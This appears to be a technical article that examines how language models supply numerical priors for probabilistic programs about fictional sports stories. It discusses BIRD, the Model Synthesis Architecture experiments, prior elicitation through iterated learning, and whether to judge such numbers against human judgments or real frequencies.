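A probabilistic program is always coherent, because running it defines a single distribution. This is an advantage over asking a language model one question after another, but it also means coherence can't separate good programs from bad ones. A program with an injury rate of 0.9 is as coherent as one with 0.05. The overseer can find a contradiction only by asking the language model for a figure that the program also implies, such as the share of tournaments with at least one pulled muscle, and comparing the answer with the program's figure. Xia and colleagues note that even among people, studies have found mixed evidence that more coherent judgements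 are more accurate.

### Ratings in words

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, avoid asking the language model for precise numbers. BIRD handles decisions between two outcomes, such as whether a government should build a charging station at a given place. The model lists the factors that matter, each with a few possible values, and then rates 128 random combinations of them on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The system converts the ratings to percentages and fits one probability for each value of each factor. With two outcomes and fitted probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the combined probability is

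q₁q₂…qₙ / (q₁q₂…qₙ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ))

This multiplies the odds. If an injury alone gives an 80% chance of losing and tiredness alone gives 60%, the odds of losing are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Together they give odds of 6 to 1, or a chance of 86%. A poor rating for one combination has a limited effect because the fit uses all 128 combinations.

The method still relies on invented numbers, because Feng and colleagues chose the percentage for each phrase. "Unlikely" means 20% and "very unlikely" means 0%, although they note that users can change these settings. Injury rates of 5% and 0.1% would probably get the same phrase. The formula also assumes that each outcome has a 50% chance before any factor is known, which may suit a choice between two options but not a rare event.

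Suppose that 5% of athletes are injured, and that each of two independent signs, such as a grimace and a weak grip, raises the chance of injury to 20% on its own. Both signs together should raise it to 54%. The formula assumes a starting point of 50%, so 20% counts as evidence against an injury and the result is 6%. Fitting to ratings of whole combinations could hide part of this error, but the fitted values would then no longer mean what an overseer might think they mean.

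Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgements on 30% more cases than the language models' direct answers did, and that choosing the more probable outcome beat step-by-step reasoning on several benchmarks. The first result doesn't show whether the probabilities match observed frequencies. For a question such as whether a busy highway is a good place for a charging station, there may be no frequency to observe, which would leave people's judgements as the only standard.

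## Comparing the programs with human judgments

Kay is fictional, so nobody can look up Kay's strength. An overseer can only check whether the program's answer matches the one most people would give. Wong and colleagues tested the Model Synthesis Architecture this way, which suits a system they built as a theory of how people think. The programs matched people's judgments well, but this is weaker evidence about numbers such as 0.05 and 0.7 than one might expect.

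### Three experiments with sports stories

Each story describes a small tournament in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon. The researchers wrote 16 patterns of results, 12 of them based on earlier tug-of-war experiments. In one pattern, two athletes are always on the same team, so a reader can't tell which of them is responsible for its results. In others, an athlete who usually wins loses once, perhaps from lack of effort.

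Every story comes with eight questions. Three are about a lasting trait, such as how strong an athlete is. Three are about something that changes between matches, which is effort in two of the sports and shooting accuracy in the biathlon. The last two are about who would win a new match and by how much.

| Experiment | What people read before the results | Stories | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A detailed description of what affects performance | 18 | 78 |
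| 2 | The names of the main variables, but not how they interact | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | A brief description, plus a new detail from a volunteer | 9 | 20 |

People answered each question by clicking five times on a scale from 0 to 100. Clicks close together meant they were confident, while two clusters meant they saw two likely answers. The researchers treated each person's clicks as samples from that person's posterior.

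For every story, the system simulated ten participants, each with its own newly written program. Wong and colleagues compared the programs with Llama-3.1-70B answering without a program, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The same model had written the programs, so this comparison shows what running a program adds. Experiments 1 and 2 also included a hand-written program for each sport, but Experiment 3 did not, because a fixed program can't account for a detail its programmer didn't expect, such as an energy drink.

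### From 81 comments to nine

The new details in Experiment 3 came from 20 other volunteers, who played the part of sports commentators. Each read a story, answered the questions, and wrote a detail that would make a particular result more or less likely. They then answered the prediction question again.

This produced 81 comments. The researchers left out volunteers whose own predictions hadn't moved in the requested direction, or who appeared to have used a language model or written spam. They also left out comments longer than one sentence. They chose nine of the remaining comments, each about one athlete and one event or fact, so a comment that it was raining would not have qualified.

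These choices are sensible for a first test, but they favour details that are easy to program. A program can represent a pulled muscle or an energy drink as a single multiplier on one athlete's strength, whereas rain might affect everyone in different ways. The direction of each effect was also clear to at least the person who wrote the comment. In this way, the experiment is like the tests on heart disease and concrete, where language models only had to get well-known directions right.

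The researchers had also added code for the order of events to the system's examples, so the published results for Experiment 3 come from a system already adjusted for stories of this kind. They also dropped a fourth sport, synchronised diving, because people seemed confused by it and their answers varied a great deal. People agreed more about the remaining sports, which can make their average answer easier for a program to match.

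### How close the answers were

Wong and colleagues used two measures of fit. *R²* is the square of the correlation between people's and the programs' average answers, and it equals 1 when the averages, plotted against each other, lie on a straight line. *Wasserstein distance* compares the full distributions of answers. It measures how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a lower value means a closer match. For comparison, they repeatedly split the people into two random halves and measured how well the halves matched each other.

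The programs generally matched people's judgments about as well as one half of the people matched the other half. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) later reported an overall R² of 0.769 between the programs and people in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

Llama's own answers usually matched human judgments less closely than the programs did, and the gap was largest in Experiment 3. The gap was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, perhaps because Llama's training data included published tug-of-war experiments. In the biathlon, the two approaches did about equally well. People said they didn't know that sport, so their answers may have been a less stable basis for comparison.

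Without a program, Llama tended to give too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe story, athlete A's teams usually beat teams that included C, but lost once in an upset. People still judged C weaker than average, while Llama rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would beat A's in the next race. A program is less likely to make this mistake because it weighs the upset against its prior and all the other results. It needs sensible numbers to do this, but many different sets would probably work well enough.

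### What the fit shows about the numbers

The most direct test would be to change the numbers and measure the fit again. For example, a researcher could replace 0.7 with 0.5 or 0.9 in the program for Kay's story and see whether its answers moved closer to people's answers or further from them. Wong and colleagues report no such test. Without it, a good fit could mean that the numbers resemble people's assumptions or that the numbers hardly affect the answers.

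Some of the numbers can't affect the score much. Kay's injury is a given fact in the story, so any injury rate above zero leads to the same answers about Kay. The rate of 0.05 matters only for the other athletes, who probably aren't injured. In Experiments 1 and 2, the questions about strength are about where an athlete would rank among 100 random athletes, so doubling everyone's strength wouldn't change any rank. The multiplier of 0.7 matters only in Kay's story, which accounts for eight of the 72 questions in Experiment 3.

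R² also fails to detect some errors in the numbers that do matter. Suppose a program answers 20, 40 and 60 to three questions, and people answer 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is perfect, because people's answers are always 40 plus half the program's answer. But the program is too low by 30, 20 and 10 points, or 20 on average.

A wrong injury multiplier can cause this kind of error. The table shows an injured athlete's chance of beating a random opponent when both pull with full effort, using the strengths from the 2023 tug-of-war program.

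| Athlete's full strength | Chance of winning, multiplier 0.7 | Chance of winning, multiplier 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14% | 24% |
| 60 | 34% | 58% |
| 80 | 62% | 86% |

If people reasoned as if the multiplier were 0.9, a program that used 0.7 would give estimates about 20 percentage points lower than theirs on average. R² would still be 0.98, because it mainly measures whether the athletes are in the same order with similar gaps between them, and both multipliers produce the same order and similar gaps.

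Wasserstein distance would detect this error, because it is never smaller than the difference between the two averages. But averaging the distance over many questions can hide the error again. If the program missed by 20 points on Kay's two predictions and nowhere else, those misses would add at most 0.6 points to the average distance over all 72 questions.

The comparison between halves is also fairly lenient. In Experiment 3, each half had only ten people. If people's average answers to a question have a standard deviation of 25 points, the averages of two groups of ten would differ by about nine points by chance. A program could then miss the true average by about eight points on every question and still be as close to the full group of 20 as the two halves were to each other. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their human data were noisy.

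One mismatch between the programs' answers and people's may involve the invented numbers. The programs' answers were smoother and more uncertain, while people's had sharper peaks. The spreads the language model wrote, such as how much effort varies between matches, may therefore be too wide for a model of how people think. People may also be more certain than the evidence justifies, or they may not express all their uncertainty in five clicks.

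### Ten programs that resemble one another

Wong and colleagues concluded from the canoe-racing answers that the programs varied too little, so the simulated participants don't count as ten independent opinions about the numbers.

The temperature settings may be part of the reason. *Temperature* controls how much a language model's output varies. The researchers used 0.5 for the background prose and 0.2 for the code, where variation can easily cause errors. When Llama answered without a program, they used 1.0, because at lower settings its answers hardly varied and matched the spread of human answers poorly.

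At a temperature of 0.2, a model that gives an injury rate of 0.05 somewhat more probability than other rates will write 0.05 nearly every time. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 it would write 0.05 half the time and 0.02 a quarter of the time, which is odds of 2 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises these odds to the fifth power, or 32 to 1. Ten programs that all contain 0.05 could therefore come from a model that also gives other rates substantial probability at a temperature of 1. The researchers could get more variety by raising the temperature or using different worked examples, but they would have to check whether the new programs still made sense.

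### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

A more direct approach is to compare people's priors with a language model's before either sees any match results. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used a method that psychologists developed for people. The model makes a prediction, the researcher generates new evidence from that prediction, and the model predicts again from the new evidence.

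In one chain, GPT-4 predicts that a 20-year-old man will live to 65. A computer then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and GPT-4 predicts how long a 51-year-old man will live. If it answers 78, the next age is a random number between 1 and 78. After enough rounds, the predictions should be samples from the model's prior for lifespans.

To see why, suppose the current value h is already a sample from the prior p(h). The computer draws evidence d from the likelihood p(d|h), so over many chains the evidence has the distribution p(d). The model then draws a new value from its posterior, p(h|d). Averaging over all the possible evidence gives

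Σ p(h|d) p(d) = p(h)

So the new value is also a sample from the prior. A chain that starts somewhere else moves towards the prior as the effect of its starting point fades.

The injury example shows how quickly this can happen. The first athlete in the chain is certainly injured, so they lose with probability 0.8. With a prior of 5%, the posterior probability of injury is 12.3% after a loss and 1.5% after a win. The next athlete is then injured with probability 0.8 × 12.3% + 0.2 × 1.5%, or 10.1%. A second round gives 5.3%, and a third gives 5.0%, which is the prior.

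This method works only if the model samples its answers from the posterior. A model that always named the more likely option would answer "healthy" after a win and after a loss, so the chain would suggest that injuries never happen. The researcher also has to generate evidence from the likelihood that the model assumes. Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 1 so that the answers would vary, but they note that nobody yet knows exactly how closely language models follow Bayesian inference.

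Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of twelve rounds for each quantity. The chains for lifespans settled in two rounds, while those for film earnings took eleven. The human results were available only as published charts, so they compared the distributions by eye.

For cause-and-effect judgments, GPT-4's priors looked much like people's. In one task, GPT-4 read how often a gene was active with and without a protein, then estimated the protein's effect. The recovered prior predicted GPT-4's later answers, but not always much better than a uniform prior did. For proteins that activate the gene, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that suppress it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72.

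The coin results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 read the results of ten tosses and predicted another 100. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, which Zhu and Griffiths describe as a match with people's priors for proportions, though few real coins behave this way. A model with no particular belief about coins could also produce this result by repeating the share of heads it had just read. Its chain would eventually produce ten heads or ten tails by chance and never change after that.

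An overseer could try a similar chain for the injury rate by telling the model how many athletes in one group pulled a muscle and asking it to predict the number in another. The groups would have to be large, because at a true rate of 1%, a group of 20 has no injuries 82% of the time, and the model might then answer zero in every round. With larger groups, a chain that settled near 1% would suggest that the 0.05 in the program differs from the rate the model uses elsewhere.

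### People's priors and the facts

People's priors can be quite accurate for familiar quantities. In *Optimal predictions in everyday cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday totals from partial information, such as a man's lifespan from his current age. For most of these totals, people's predictions were close to those calculated from real frequencies.

For five of the six everyday quantities, including film running times and cake baking times, the most common values were about the same for people and GPT-4. The exception was the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, for which GPT-4's prior differed from people's. People overestimated how long pharaohs ruled, apparently because they had modern lifespans in mind, and Zhu and Griffiths judged GPT-4's predictions to be more appropriate.

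If GPT-4 were scored on how closely it matched people's judgments, it would score lower for being more accurate about pharaohs. People may also overestimate how often tug-of-war players pull shoulder muscles, since most people have seen more dramatic injuries on television than uneventful tug-of-war matches. If language models overestimated the injury rate for the same reason, their estimates would match people's but still be wrong.

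### Turning words into numbers

The system wrote "rare" in its prose before it wrote 0.05 in its code, so an overseer can also check what number people attach to words like "rare". The next table is based on results from a 2015 survey of English speakers, reported in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

| Phrase | Median probability | Spread, in percentage points |
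|---|---|---|
| Likely | 70% | ± 11 |
| About even | 50% | ± 5 |
| Unlikely | 20% | ± 15 |
| Improbable | 10% | ± 18 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | ± 17 |
| Almost no chance | 2% | ± 17 |

The survey list doesn't include "rare". The closest phrase may be "highly unlikely", and its median of 5% is the number Llama wrote for the pulled muscle. But people disagreed widely about this phrase, so many other numbers would fit their judgments just as well. BIRD, the method that converts verbal ratings into percentages, has a default of 20% for "unlikely", which matches the survey, but its 0% for "very unlikely" is lower than the survey's median for even "almost no chance".

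Averages can hide such disagreements. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of people into one number per phrase, as a standard for language models. For "likely", one of these studies, from 1967, gives a mean of 72%, while in another, from 1982, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people split into two groups on "possible", one near zero and the other near 50%. A model that assigned 25% to "possible" would be close to the average but would agree with hardly anyone.

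The meaning of a word can also depend on what it describes. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which language models interpreted phrases like "unlikely" much as people do, but the models' beliefs about the statement distorted their answers. This is an error if the aim is to find out what a speaker meant, but it may help if the aim is to estimate a rate, because a "rare" injury in tug-of-war and a "rare" injury in chess probably have different rates.

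Even perfect agreement about what "rare" means would test only the last step, from the word to 0.05. It wouldn't show that pulled muscles are rare, or how rare they are. If the true rate were one in a thousand, people might call the injury rare and still read "rare" as 5%.

### Training a model on the programs' answers

Zhang and colleagues reuse the idea of writing programs for stories, but for a different purpose. Their method, *Program-based Posterior Training* (PPT), treats the programs' answers as the truth and trains other language models to reproduce them. It has four steps:

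1. A language model writes a story and questions about sports, healthcare or another subject, such as a contest between watchmakers.
2. A language model writes a probabilistic program for the story in Pyro, a language based on Python.
3. The program computes a posterior for each question.
4. A smaller language model learns to give the same posterior without running a program.

The data set has 14,912 stories and 59,633 questions. For training, the researchers put each answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and divide the program's posterior among the whole numbers. If pₖ is the program's probability for the number k and p̂ₖ is the language model's, the training minimises

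−Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ

The training loss is smallest when the model's distribution equals the program's. If the program gives 36 a probability of 3%, the model learns to write "36" about 3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. On sports stories with human answers, training raised R² with people from 0.509 to 0.775, compared with 0.769 for the MSA programs. A trained small model could therefore match people about as well as the programs did, without anyone running a program for each new story. But the training data came from a very similar process, with the same patterns of results and similar prompts, so this score doesn't independently confirm the MSA programs' numbers.

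Other benchmarks, such as OpenEstimate, the test with measured figures on health, jobs and company funding, provide evidence from outside the programs. After training, Llama's average error on OpenEstimate fell by about a fifth, from 29.0 to 23.3. The made-up stories contain no facts about these figures, so the improvement probably came from better use of what the model already knew. Before training, for example, the model often favoured multiples of ten.

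The next table gives Llama's results on multiple-choice tests. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0.281 means a gap of about 28 percentage points. The last column shows *temperature scaling*, a simpler correction that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its confidence with one number per test.

| Test | Accuracy, before and after PPT | Calibration error before | After PPT | Temperature scaling only |
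|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 60.0%, 61.2% | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.2%, 43.2% | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.245 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.6%, 66.8% | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 78.6%, 79.6% | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 54.5%, 58.1% | 0.289 | 0.094 | 0.126 |

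PPT made the model much less overconfident and slightly more accurate. On three of the five tests, however, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error more than PPT did, although it has to be fitted separately for each test. Combining the two worked better than temperature scaling alone on every test except HellaSwag. A sixth test, on choosing flights for a user, has an ideal Bayesian answer. PPT raised accuracy on this test from 37.8% to 39.3%, where guessing among the three options would give 33%.

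Training on full posteriors worked better than training on their averages, so the information about uncertainty was useful. But this is only weak evidence that the numbers in the programs were right, because a model can learn from thousands of examples that a few match results leave a lot of uncertainty, even if every injury rate in those examples is wrong.

### When two sets of programs agree

Zhang and colleagues also compared their programs with the published MSA programs on the same stories and found that the posteriors agreed closely. The comparison is a good way to catch coding errors, because the two sets use different programming languages, but it is weak evidence that the supplied numbers are right. Language models wrote both sets, and Zhang and colleagues based their prompts on those of Wong and colleagues, so both sets could easily contain the same errors, as repeated answers to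 the same question often do.

If both programs used an injury rate of 0.05 when the true rate was 0.001, they would agree perfectly. A model trained on either program would learn to answer 50% instead of 1.9% after three losses.

Some of the published training answers look doubtful. In a story about pickleball, Tariq and Leo win comfortably on a calm morning and later lose narrowly to Sarah and Maya in strong wind, when Leo may be tired. One question asks for the probability that Tariq and Leo would comfortably beat the same opponents in calm conditions the next morning. The training answer is 0, which can be read in two ways, and the story supports neither. Taken literally, it means that a comfortable win is practically impossible. But the model's general instructions say that a low number favours the first team when a question asks who will win, so the 0 might instead mean that a win is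 practically certain.

Treating the programs' answers as correct also affects how well other models seem to perform. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model than the small Llama model, was further from the programs' answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even strong models do badly on these questions. They may be right, but Gemini may instead have made different and equally reasonable assumptions about fatigue or effort. The athletes are fictional, so there are no real results to check the answers against. Zhang and colleagues say that the quality of the training depends on how faithfully the programs represent the stories, and they suggest having people audit the programs.

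### When to match people and when to match the facts

The right standard depends on what someone wants to use the number for.

| Use | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people will think | People's own answers | How long visitors to a museum expect a pharaoh to have ruled |
| Understanding or choosing words | What speakers and readers mean by them | The strength that counts as "pretty strong" |
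| Predicting what will happen | Measured frequencies and effects | How often athletes pull a shoulder muscle |

Wong and colleagues wanted to explain how people think, so human answers were the right standard for their experiments. A program with the true injury rate could be a worse theory of human reasoning if most people have the rate wrong. Wong and colleagues suggest that researchers could judge future systems on both accuracy and agreement with people.

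Human judgments can also set the standard for how a model words its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the average probabilities people assign to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to choose phrases that fit a model's confidence. If readers take "likely" to mean about 70%, a model that is 70% confident should use that word. The confidence itself still has to match how often the model is right.

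A coach deciding whether to rest an athlete needs to know the real injury rate. People's estimates can be evidence of that rate if they have relevant experience, such as a physiotherapist who has treated tug-of-war teams. Most participants in an online experiment have never counted such injuries, so surveying more of them would only give a more precise estimate of what people believe.

Some programs can be compared with both human judgments and physical outcomes. *Modeling Generalizable Physical Reasoning as Language-Guided Synthesis of Probabilistic Simulation Programs* introduces Physical Reasoning via Interpretable Synthesis of Models (PRISM), a framework in which language models help write programs about physical situations. If such a program predicts whether a stack of blocks will fall, a researcher can ask people what they expect and then build the stack. A friction value that matched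 people's guesses but not the real blocks would be useful for studying intuition, but an engineer would have to replace it.
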